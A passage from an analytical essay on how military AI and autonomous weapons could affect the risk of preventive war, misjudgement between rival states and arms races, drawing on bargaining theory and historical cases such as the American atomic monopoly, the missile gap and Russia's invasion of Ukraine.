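Fearon emphasises that a declining state may attack even if it never expects its rival to attack it, because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later. Before 1914, for example, a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without invading Austria-Hungary or Germany. Russian leaders might have liked to promise restraint, but the promise would have been worth little, because Austria-Hungary would have had to tolerate a tougher Russian policy once Russia was stronger. Even so, German leaders seem to have hoped at first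 that Russia would back down in July 1914. Fearon concludes that fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but probably did not cause the war on its own.

Concessions can create the same problem if they make the other side stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union small islands that Stalin apparently wanted to defend Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. Powell (2006) shows that disputes of this kind, preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks all involve the same basic mechanism. A state asked to hand over its advanced chips to an AI rival would have the same reason to refuse as Finland did.

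### When the lead itself tempts the stronger side

Shifts in power do not explain every war between unequal states. Debs points to the Soviet Union and Finland in 1939, and the United States and Iraq in 1990 and 2003, where the stronger side had at least three times the material capabilities of the weaker. Russia had about five times Ukraine's in 2022. He argues that a much stronger state expects a war to be decisive, so that it would never have to make concessions to its opponent again. It therefore makes a harsh demand that only an opponent with weak forces and little will to fight would accept. The opponent may refuse because it hopes to survive the first battle and outlast the attacker.

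This matters for autonomous weapons because their supporters may expect them to deliver a quick and final victory. A government with that expectation could be tempted to attack even if it thought its lead would last. But Debs's mechanism depends on uncertainty about how well the opponent would fight. If the stronger state knew this exactly, it could make an offer the opponent would accept.

A strong state may also struggle to convince a weaker one that complying will leave it safe. Libya agreed to give up its nuclear programme after the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, and eight years later NATO-backed rebels deposed and killed its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. That gave North Korea reason to be wary when an American official proposed the "Libya model" in 2018. Debs doubts that such distrust is enough to cause war, because a weaker state that expects worse terms later can ask for more at the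 start.

### When nobody is sure that a shift is coming

The two-year example assumes that both states know what is about to happen. Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to arm, which a government can try to hide. If its rival can see the whole programme, the threat of preventive war deters the government from starting, and peace holds. If the government can arm in secret, it may be tempted to finish before its rival can react. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

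Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a secret weapons programme would eventually do the rival 100 units of harm and a preventive war would do it 20. If the war is certain to stop the programme, the rival expects to gain by attacking whenever it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the programme exists. It might therefore attack even if it thought the other state probably had no such programme. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because it believed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but inspectors later found that Iraq was not.

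Uncertainty can also favour peace. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that models of commitment problems predict too many wars because they assume that states know how power will shift. States actually have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. In the two-year example, if the declining state thought there was only a 50% chance of the jump to 0.7 and expected no change otherwise, peace would be worth up to 1.5 − c to it, and it would have no need to attack.

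That result depends on the rising state making large concessions in the first year. A government that denies having a secret programme is unlikely to make concessions over it, so hidden arming is more dangerous than ordinary uncertainty about the future. Autonomous weapons may be particularly hard to detect, because a software update could make remotely piloted drones autonomous with no visible change, whereas a uranium enrichment plant needs a large building and unusual equipment.

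### The American atomic monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them. The government never came close to launching a preventive war, although the case for one looks strong under the simple model and some Americans argued for it. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet test, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The administration disowned his speech, and President Truman rejected preventive war in a broadcast a few days later.

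One reason for this restraint is that the monopoly gave the United States less of an advantage than it seems to in hindsight. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. American planners did not expect an atomic attack to make the Soviet Union surrender, and they thought the Soviet army could overrun much of western Europe in response. War would not have settled the future as it does in the two-year example, and the losses would have been very high. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the American monopoly.

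American intelligence also misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. In July 1949 it thought mid-1953 was the most likely date, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. A government that believes it has four more years feels less pressure to act. Moral and political objections also mattered, since many American officials thought their country should not launch a surprise attack.

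The United States tried to negotiate before its monopoly ended. Its Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed to put atomic energy under international control, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its programme first and trust the Americans to disarm later. It refused, and the talks failed over a commitment problem much like the one Fearon describes.

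The American nuclear monopoly shows that a state can hold an enormous technical lead, expect to lose it and still not attack. It is weaker evidence that such leads are safe in general, because the Soviet Union could have responded with a very large army. A weaker rival would have been much less able to deter an attack.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

States have attacked weaker rivals' nuclear programmes several times. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria did not retaliate. Each target was a single known site, and Israel could expect the consequences of an attack to be bearable.

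The attacks on Iran that began in June 2025 were much larger. Israel started bombing nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders on 13 June, two days before Iran and the United States were due to hold more talks. American forces struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. But American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a bomb, while Israel's government said it had intelligence of concrete steps towards one. The two allies disagreed in public about whether Iran was building a weapon, and Debs and Monteiro consider that kind of uncertainty dangerous.

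Israel also had an unusually large military advantage at the time, having badly damaged Iran's air defences and the forces of Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah in 2024. The prospect of an Iranian bomb was decades old by then, so this temporary lead probably influenced the timing, as did fear of a coming shift.

Governments have been more cautious when the target could hit back hard. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. In 1994 the Clinton administration prepared plans to bomb North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, then chose to negotiate, partly because a war could have devastated Seoul. Both countries later built nuclear arsenals.

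Preventive strikes may also fail to remove the threat. Some historians argue that the attack on Osirak pushed Iraq into a larger, secret programme. Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors in July 2025, and they could no longer confirm where its enriched uranium was. A strike that only delays a rival, or makes its programme harder to watch, is worth much less than the decisive war in the two-year example. Autonomous weapons would probably be an even harder target, because a state can spread their production across many ordinary factories and copy their software.

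### Preventive war in the race for advanced AI

Large AI projects are easier to locate than drone factories because they depend on huge data centres. In a RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether a state might attack to stop a rival from developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, if it already had AGI, to stop others from catching up. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. They developed a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and examined three scenarios in which that pressure could lead to an attack. They judged the probability of war to be low, but thought war to preserve a monopoly on AGI was more likely than war to prevent a monopoly.

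The two-year example suggests why a state with an AGI monopoly might be more dangerous than a rival without AGI. The state with AGI may be far ahead, so even a small recovery by its rival could more than double the rival's chance of winning. It may also expect to win with few losses, whereas a state without AGI would have to attack a strong opponent, probably before anyone knew how much AGI would change the military balance. However, the United States had the stronger motive during its atomic monopoly and did not act on it, which is a reason for some doubt. Other analysts, who expect states to threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, rate the danger of conflict much higher than Burdette and Demelash do.

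Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are among those who see a serious danger in an American race to be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Supporters of such a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If both assumptions are true, Katzke and Futerman reply, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might then attack data centres or chip factories with cyber operations, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

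The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals did not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would have no reason to race them. Keeping the project secret could also work, but it would be difficult given the energy, buildings and staff required. Rivals might also hold back because they thought they could still win, but the race would have to be so close that the United States had no time to make its systems safe. If the rivals could steal the technology, they would have less reason to attack, but the American lead would disappear.

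Supporters of an American lead think the alternative is worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Katzke and Futerman quote, wrote in 2024 that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. If so, a democracy that held back could be dominated by an authoritarian rival that did not. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued the same year that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". Organski's theory gives this view some support, since a rival that is clearly weaker has little reason to fight. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's finding that a restrained leader can sometimes keep the peace more easily than two equals also gives it some support. But both arguments concern a lead that already exists, and the preventive motive is strongest while the leader is still pulling ahead, when the laggard can still hope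 to stop it.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a state would gain by winning the race alone. Katzke and Futerman describe the choice as a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these numbers, a state does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. If racing alone were worth 8, that chance would have to be more than one in three. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the rival did. Katzke and Futerman put the value low because the winner might lose control of its system or see its own democracy collapse. Someone who thinks those risks are small would choose a higher number and could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

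Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's new military capabilities, rather than try to win the AGI race or slow it down. The aim is to survive the transition whoever is ahead. In the two-year example, this would reduce how far the balance could move against the United States, and therefore its reason to attack first.

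Katzke and Futerman accept that the preventive motive would be much weaker if AI improved gradually. Rivals could then keep up, and no single project would give its owner a decisive advantage. Autonomous weapons have mostly developed gradually so far. Russia and Ukraine, for instance, have repeatedly copied and countered each other's drones within months. While progress stays gradual, autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to shift power fast enough to justify a preventive war between major powers. A government could still attack, however, if it wrongly believed a sudden shift was coming.

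## Why states misjudge each other's military AI

Rivals may disagree widely about who would win a war fought with AI. A government may hold a lead that its rival cannot see, or fear a lead that its rival doesn't have. These mistakes have different effects on the temptation to attack and the fear of being attacked.

### Real and imagined leads

Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and war would leave each of them 0.1 worse off. A has a 0.4 chance of winning without a lead in military AI and a 0.7 chance with one. A will accept no less than it expects to get from fighting, which is its own estimate of its chance of winning minus 0.1. B will concede no more than its own estimate of A's chance plus 0.1.

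| Situation | True chance that A wins | A's estimate | B's estimate | Least A accepts | Most B concedes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lead that both see | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Real lead that only A sees | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A imagines a lead of its own | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| B imagines that A leads | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Suppose state A has a lead over state B in military AI. When both states see that lead, A has little temptation to attack, and B, though afraid, can avoid war by making concessions, at least as long as the lead isn't growing.

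If only A sees its lead, A demands at least 0.6 and B offers at most 0.5. A is then strongly tempted to attack. B's lack of fear adds to the temptation, because a government that feels safe doesn't disperse its aircraft or look for new allies, which makes a surprise attack easier.

If state A only imagines its lead in military AI, it makes the same demand of state B as it would with a real lead, and B refuses just as calmly. A then starts a war that it will probably lose. Neither government can tell from the talks alone whether A's lead is real.

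If B wrongly believes that A leads, A is no more tempted to attack than before. B would concede up to 0.8, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. But B also expects a surprise attack by A to do it great harm, so it takes less fear of an attack to make B strike first. If B thinks A's lead is still growing, it also has a preventive motive to attack. Overestimating a rival therefore makes compromise easier but also makes a panicked first strike more likely. The same is true if A has a real lead that only B has noticed.

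### When both sides expect to do well

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when a crisis has no diplomatic solution because "both sides have conflicting estimates of their bargaining power" (quoted in Slantchev and Tarar, 2011, *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*). Political scientists call this mutual optimism. No settlement is acceptable to both sides when A's estimate of its own chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of that chance by more than the combined costs of war. If A's estimate is 0.7 and B's is 0.4, the difference is 0.3, which is larger than combined costs of 0.2.

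If war cost each side 0.2, the same disagreement would leave room for a deal, because A would accept 0.5 and B would concede 0.6. A weapon that makes war look less costly is therefore dangerous even if it changes nobody's estimate of who would win. Bargaining can also fail when only one side expects to win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and B puts A's chance at 0.6. At the earlier, lower cost of war, B expects to lose but still refuses A's terms, because it expects to do better by fighting than by accepting them.

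Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, object that rational governments would not continue to disagree so widely about their chances of winning. They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both then agree to play, the player with the higher number wins 1 from the other, and each pays a small fee. If either declines, neither gains or loses anything.

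A naive Alice would play with a 4 or more, since a 4 beats three of Bob's six possible numbers and loses to two. But Bob will reason the same way and agree to play only with at least a 4, so Alice's 4 can at best tie. She should therefore wait for a 5. Bob can work this out too, so he also waits for a 5, and now a 5 can only tie or lose. That leaves only the 6s, but two 6s tie and both players pay the fee for nothing, so nobody ever plays.

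Fey and Ramsay argue that states should learn from an opponent's willingness to fight. If secret tests lead a government to expect its drones to win easily, but the enemy still refuses to back down, the enemy may have good test results of its own. Fey and Ramsay prove that mutual optimism cannot cause war when either side can always choose a settlement instead. The result holds even if leaders make certain mistakes in handling information, such as taking it at face value.

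Slantchev and Tarar reply that the result comes from the power to choose a settlement, not from optimism. In one of their examples, a state would rather fight because it would get 0.25 from war and 0.2 from the settlement, but Fey and Ramsay's rules let its opponent impose the settlement. Alice can refuse a bet, but a state cannot refuse to be invaded, so to avoid war it has to offer terms that the other side prefers to fighting.

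In their model, as in Powell's, a rational government may run a risk of war to avoid conceding too much, but here it is unsure of its rival's strength rather than its rival's costs. Suppose A holds very little of the prize and demands more. B doesn't know whether A is strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 chance. An offer of 0.6 would satisfy A in either case and leave B with 0.4. An offer of 0.3 would satisfy only a weak A. If B thinks A is 30 per cent likely to be strong, the low offer gives B 0.7 with probability 0.7 and a war worth 0.2 with probability 0.3. That averages 0.55, more than 0.4, so B makes the low offer and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. B would make the generous offer only if it thought A was more than 60 per cent likely to be strong.

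If state A is strong, it would like to prove its strength and avoid war, but state B has little reason to believe claims that A would also make if it were weak.

In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), Fey and Ramsay replied that when either side can start a war alone, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, war occurs exactly when there is mutual optimism, but only one side has private information. Slantchev and Tarar's mechanism still works despite this objection, though Blainey's claim does not hold as a general law. Widely different estimates of strength don't make war certain, but a government that cannot tell a strong rival from a bluffing one may reasonably risk war.

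Slantchev and Tarar also assume that A knows its own strength. A state that wrongly believes it has a lead doesn't, so B can learn very little from its confidence. Fey and Ramsay's advice to learn from a rival's willingness to fight works only if that willingness is based on real information rather than, for example, a manufacturer's marketing.

### Why military AI is hard to measure

Analysts can count missiles and aircraft in satellite photographs. AI "escapes easy counting", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts it, and existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A photograph of a thousand drones shows a rival how many there are, but not whether they can recognise a camouflaged tank or keep working when someone jams their satellite navigation. The paper predicts that governments will reach different conclusions about how AI affects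 the balance of power.

Even full access to a rival's software would not show how well it would perform in war, because performance also depends on the data behind it, the training of the people who use it and what the opponent does. Suppose a hypothetical drone finds and destroys its target in 80 per cent of trials. If decoys and jamming cut that to 20 per cent in war, a thousand drones will destroy about 200 targets instead of 800. Trials that were run properly could still miss this drop, because the enemy may not have bought the decoys until the war began.

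Companies that sell military AI benefit from high estimates of its capabilities. An article in War on the Rocks by academic researchers on mission planning describes a noticeable gap between the capabilities that defence technology companies portray and what is realistic in complex operations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that the states that gain most from technological change are usually those that develop the best strategy and doctrine for it. A rival that counts patents or data centres will miss differences in strategy and doctrine.

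Appearances can also mislead experts. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, retells the strategist Edward Luttwak's example of Cold War warships. Soviet ships looked invincible because their missiles, guns and antennae were on deck, while American ships, which were much better, looked feeble because their missiles were inside the hull. Luttwak called advanced weapons "black boxes" in peacetime, and the term fits even better when a weapon's main component is software.

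War provides better evidence of what military AI can do. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls Ukraine the clearest case of a smaller war serving as a laboratory for AI-enabled warfare, where armies prove new systems in combat rather than on test ranges. Other governments can watch the results, which should bring their estimates of these systems closer together. But they see how a system performs against Russian or Ukrainian forces, which change their methods every few months, and have to guess how it would perform over the Taiwan Strait.

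### Concealing and revealing

A state with a real lead could try to narrow the disagreement by showing what it has. This works for a tank, which is just as useful once the enemy knows about it, but other weapons depend on secrecy. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give the example of alleged American efforts to use cyber and electronic means to disable North Korean missiles before launch. If North Korea learned which weaknesses these methods exploit, it could repair them.

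A state with a weapon that can disable an enemy's missiles has no good way to use it for deterrence. If the state keeps the weapon secret, it deters nobody. If it only announces the weapon, the enemy will probably think it is bluffing, as the opponent does in Slantchev and Tarar's model. A demonstration would be convincing but would also show the enemy what to fix. During the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring later gave the secret away, the Soviet Union made its submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover part of the lost ability.

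In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), Green and Long conclude that states in a long peacetime competition are more likely to reveal a capability if they could replace it and doubt that the adversary can counter it. For example, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence communications. It had other ways to listen, and Green and Long think the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change of procedures. By contrast, the United States seems to have kept quiet about Canopy Wing, an alleged programme to interfere with Soviet military command, because the Soviet Union could have closed the gaps it exploited fairly easily.

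Military AI probably includes some capabilities that a state can safely reveal and others that lose value once revealed. A state can show that it is able to build a hundred thousand drones a month without making them less useful. Showing how its software tells tanks from decoys is much riskier, because the enemy could then build better decoys. States therefore have reason to show how many weapons they can build but hide how well those weapons work, which is what their rivals most need to know.

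States have ways around the dilemma. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked, while apparently feeding it false details about how. As late as 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that how a state reveals something matters as well as whether it does, but also that officials may misread such signals if they lack the background to judge them. A crisis can also change the balance between concealing and revealing a capability. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* says a state might reveal a secret capability as a substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risk in brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

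In 2016 a US deputy secretary of defence said publicly that his department would reveal some capabilities to deter rivals and conceal others in case it had to fight. Rivals who hear of such selective disclosure know that hidden capabilities exist but have to guess what they are. A confident government may decide that they amount to little, while a nervous one may assume that they include whatever it fears most.

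Secrecy can also mislead the state that owns the weapon. Holmes warns that crews who never practise with a weapon under realistic conditions will probably get less out of it in war. Green and Long report that even many participants in classified American war games don't know what the most secret programmes do and have to trust that the programmes will work. One war gamer called them "magic pixie dust". A leader could easily come to believe in an imaginary lead this way.

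### Too much confidence and too little

Michael Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that confidence in a new technology tends to change over time, and that early on people expect more than it can do. Users who trust a machine too much stop checking it, a tendency called automation bias. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down friendly aircraft that the system had wrongly identified as hostile. Horowitz also cites an experiment in which people monitored a display with or without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other reliable information.

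Disappointment and accidents then lead users to underrate the technology, which Horowitz calls a trust gap. In the American Civil War, Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles even though breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature, and their army probably fought less well as a result. With enough experience, users' expectations come to match the technology's performance. Horowitz calls this calibration.

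He considers overconfidence the most dangerous stage for crises. A government might rely too heavily on an algorithm that detects incoming missiles, or take more risks because it thinks AI surveillance gives it an advantage. In a trust gap, officials may instead ignore a system that could have shown an alarm was false. A little distrust can still be useful, since it makes officers check a missile warning before acting on it.

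Horowitz presents the stages as a simplified model. Some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily and never had a hype period. An accident can also send a military back to distrust, and people in the same government will not all be at the same stage. He and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI tend to be the most overconfident. This is worrying because ministers and senior commanders often have about that level of knowledge.

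His account of how people judge the technology they use also has consequences for rivals. Suppose state A is overconfident about its own AI and state B is in a trust gap about AI in general. A might then put its chance of winning at 0.7 while B puts A's chance at 0.4, which leaves no settlement both would accept. If both are overconfident about A's AI, their estimates are wrong but agree, so a deal exists. Bargaining may therefore be most dangerous when one government has stopped overestimating the AI and the other hasn't. Rapid progress makes this more likely, because experience with last year's system may be a poor guide to this year's.

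In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) sees a great deal of hype about how much military AI will transform deterrence, especially among people who work in the AI sector. Horowitz would expect this in the overconfident stage. However, hype affects the danger of war only if it reaches the people who decide whether to go to war, and most armed forces are slow to trust new equipment.

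### Is ambiguity the main danger?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from uncertainty about AI rather than from its power. Her chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She is most worried about a long period before AGI arrives, in which governments know that something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. Governments tend to assume the worst when they are this uncertain, which intensifies the security dilemma. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, and this contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

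Kreps concludes that reaching AGI quickly and fairly openly could be safer than reaching it slowly and secretly. Her argument assumes only that governments can follow each other's progress through signs such as published test results and computing power in use. She hopes that governments will use AGI, once it exists, to forecast how a blockade or sanctions would play out. If rivals tested their plans in similar simulations, they might misread each other less often.

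Kreps takes several objections seriously. Development could produce a patchwork of secret systems that are almost AGI and fail in unpredictable ways. Governments might treat a simulation as neutral truth when it only reflects their own false assumptions. Rare errors could build up over a chain of decisions and cause escalation that nobody wanted. States also face a prisoner's dilemma, since one that opens up while its rival hides may put itself at a disadvantage. She answers that openness can grow in small steps that each side can check, that militaries should agree in advance on how to handle errors, and that even rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake.

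Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes nearly the opposite view in the same collection. He thinks the speed of competition is the danger, because companies and governments cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments decide.

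The case for openness is stronger than the case for speed. A fast, secret race would shorten the period of ambiguity, but it would also make each mistake larger, since a rival could be further ahead than anyone guessed. Openness helps when a government fears a lead that doesn't exist. If the lead is real and growing, however, openness lets the lagging state see exactly how little time it has left to act, and the commitment problem remains. The lagging state then also needs to know what the leader intends to do. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States might avert a preventive war simply by making adversaries more confident, even if not certain, that it would not trample them.

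### The bomber and missile gaps

The United States twice feared a Soviet lead that did not exist, the first time in bombers. At a Moscow air show in July 1955, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few heavy bombers past foreign observers more than once. American intelligence already knew the Soviet Union was building such aircraft, and it raised its projections for around 1960 to between 600 and 800 bombers. The Soviet Union had fewer than 200 by then, while the United States had more than 500 B-52s alone.

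After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the worry shifted to missiles. In 1958, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting about his factories. By September 1961, satellite photographs had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, and historians now usually put the number at four.

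President Eisenhower doubted both the bomber gap and the missile gap, partly because U-2 spy plane photographs of Soviet territory showed few bombers or missiles. But he could not publish the photographs without exposing the flights, so his critics kept believing in a gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. Green and Long describe the same problem, except that here the secret was a way of seeing the rival's weakness.

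As the four cases would suggest, the imagined Soviet lead caused fear, but it did not cause an American attack. The United States had a large bomber force and responded mainly by building more weapons. In October 1961 Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric announced that American nuclear forces were in fact far superior. Some historians think the speech, by exposing Soviet weakness, contributed to Khrushchev's decision to place missiles in Cuba in 1962. If they are right, ending the ambiguity about missile numbers helped bring about the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War, which is a problem for Kreps's argument.

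The "missile gap", the mistaken American belief that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles, lasted about four years and ended because analysts could count launch sites in satellite photographs. A mistaken belief about a gap in military AI might last longer, since photographs can't show what software can do.

### Expectations before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia attacked Ukraine in February 2022 believing it had an overwhelming advantage. Later research on its plans suggests that it expected the main fighting to last about ten days. Many outsiders were almost as confident. General Mark Milley, America's most senior officer, reportedly told members of Congress early that month that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Ukrainian forces held the capital, and Russian troops had withdrawn from the area around it by early April.

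Observers misjudged supply, planning, maintenance and the willingness of Ukrainians to fight, all of which are harder to see than tanks and aircraft. Secret weapons had little to do with this mistake, since satellites had photographed the Russian build-up for months and both armies' tanks and aircraft were well known. Russia's leaders also seem to have received poor intelligence about Ukrainian politics from people who told them what they wanted to hear.

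Russia's invasion of Ukraine fits the case of a state that wrongly believes it has a military lead. Russia was strongly tempted to attack, and Ukraine's government was not frightened enough to give in. It is less clear that this was mutual optimism. Ukraine's president had publicly played down the danger of a full invasion, so Russia had few signs of how hard the country would resist and would have found it difficult to apply Fey and Ramsay's lesson about a rival's willingness to fight. Misjudgement was also not the only cause of the war. President Putin had political aims in Ukraine, and with a more accurate estimate he might have postponed them but not given them up.

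Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American and Russian officials both counted the Russian army's equipment correctly but overestimated what the army could do with it, even though they had separate sources and opposite interests. Military AI depends even more on things that nobody can count, so broad agreement among experts about which country leads would be weak evidence that they are right.

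## Arms races: how states answer a believed lead

A government that believes its rival leads in military AI will usually buy more weapons rather than attack or give in. That may restore the balance, but it may also frighten the rival into buying more, so that both states spend more without becoming safer. In the First World War, for example, Germany developed poison gas partly because it feared French work on the same weapon. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, points out that gas added to the suffering on both sides without giving either a significant advantage.

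### Arms races and ordinary modernisation

Armed forces replace old equipment even when they have no particular enemy in mind, so rising spending alone doesn't make an arms race. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) counted an arms race only when two or more states of roughly equal strength increased their military spending abnormally fast at the same time. The states also had to be reacting to each other's forces, not spending more for domestic reasons, and their defence policies had to depend heavily on each other.

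Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent and sometimes as much as 25. A budget doubles in about 16 years at 4.5 per cent annual growth and in less than four at 20 per cent. On this definition, a navy that replaces its ageing destroyers with better ones is modernising rather than racing, even if it has a rival in mind. Britain and Germany were racing before 1914 because each was building battleships to outdo the other. Other scholars use different thresholds or none at all.

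### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a state that arms for its own protection usually makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could cut off the trade of any country with a coast. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey overlooked the German colonies and merchant ships that the British navy could seize in any quarrel.

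Jervis argues that two things determine how severe this dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he measures by how much a state must spend on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose it takes 50 cents. If one state spends an extra $100 million, its rival can offset this with $50 million, the first state responds with $25 million, and the responses soon become negligible. In total, the first state adds about $133 million and the rival about $67 million. But if it takes $1.20 to offset a dollar, spending grows from $100 million to $120 million to $144 million, with nothing in the exchange to stop it.

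The other is whether observers can tell forces for attack from forces for defence. Forts cannot be used to invade, so a state that relies on them shows its neighbours that they are safe. An aggressor has to buy other weapons, which gives its neighbours warning. Many weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its advancing army.

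Jervis combines the two into four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces for attack and defence look alike** | Arms races are likely, and even peaceful states have reason to strike first | States alarm one another, but all can be fairly secure |
| **Forces for attack and defence look different** | Aggression may succeed, but peaceful states can avoid threatening others and will get some warning | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone |

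Jervis thinks most of history resembles the top right of the table. Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left, but only because its leaders overrated attack. He argues that if they had understood how strongly machine guns and trenches favoured the defence, they would have been in the bottom right, the safest of the four cells. A false belief about what a weapon can do may therefore start an arms race that its real capabilities would not justify.

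Restraint can be the wrong answer to the dilemma. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who observes that making a rival less secure can help deter it, and that arming is sometimes rational even if the rival arms in reply. Between the world wars, Britain and France trusted in the strength of the defence and feared provoking Germany, so they kept their forces unthreatening. This would have worked with a contented Germany, but Hitler's government looked for ways to break through their defences.

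### Attack and defence with autonomous weapons

The war in Ukraine suggests that drones favour the defence on land, where cheap drones and constant surveillance have inflicted very heavy losses on massed attacks by armoured vehicles. In long-range attack, however, the attacker has a large advantage on Jervis's test, because a Russian Shahed-type drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and a Patriot missile that shoots one down costs several million. Ukraine has since built interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each, which may shift the advantage to the defender. A government that plans its forces several years ahead can't be sure which side the technology will favour by the time those forces are ready.

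It is also difficult to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Jervis treats immobility as the clearest sign of a defensive weapon, and weapons that depend on surprise as almost always offensive. A gun that protects a ship from missiles counts as defensive under the first test, as does an interceptor drone that can fly only a few kilometres. But a small drone that can stop a column of tanks can also clear the way for one. Observers can learn something from a drone's range and where its owner keeps it, but they cannot see what its software allows it to do.

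Autonomous weapons therefore probably belong in the top row of the table, where each side's purchases alarm the other. It is still unclear whether they belong on the left or the right, so much depends on what governments believe. If leaders decide that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons will win wars, they will feel pressure to out-produce their rivals, even if they are wrong.

### How misjudgement feeds a build-up

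The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker, described arms races with a pair of equations. Let x and y stand for the amounts of arms that two states hold. Then

yearly change in x = ay − mx + g

yearly change in y = bx − ny + h

The rates a and b measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, and m and n measure how strongly the burden of each state's own arms holds it back. The constants g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

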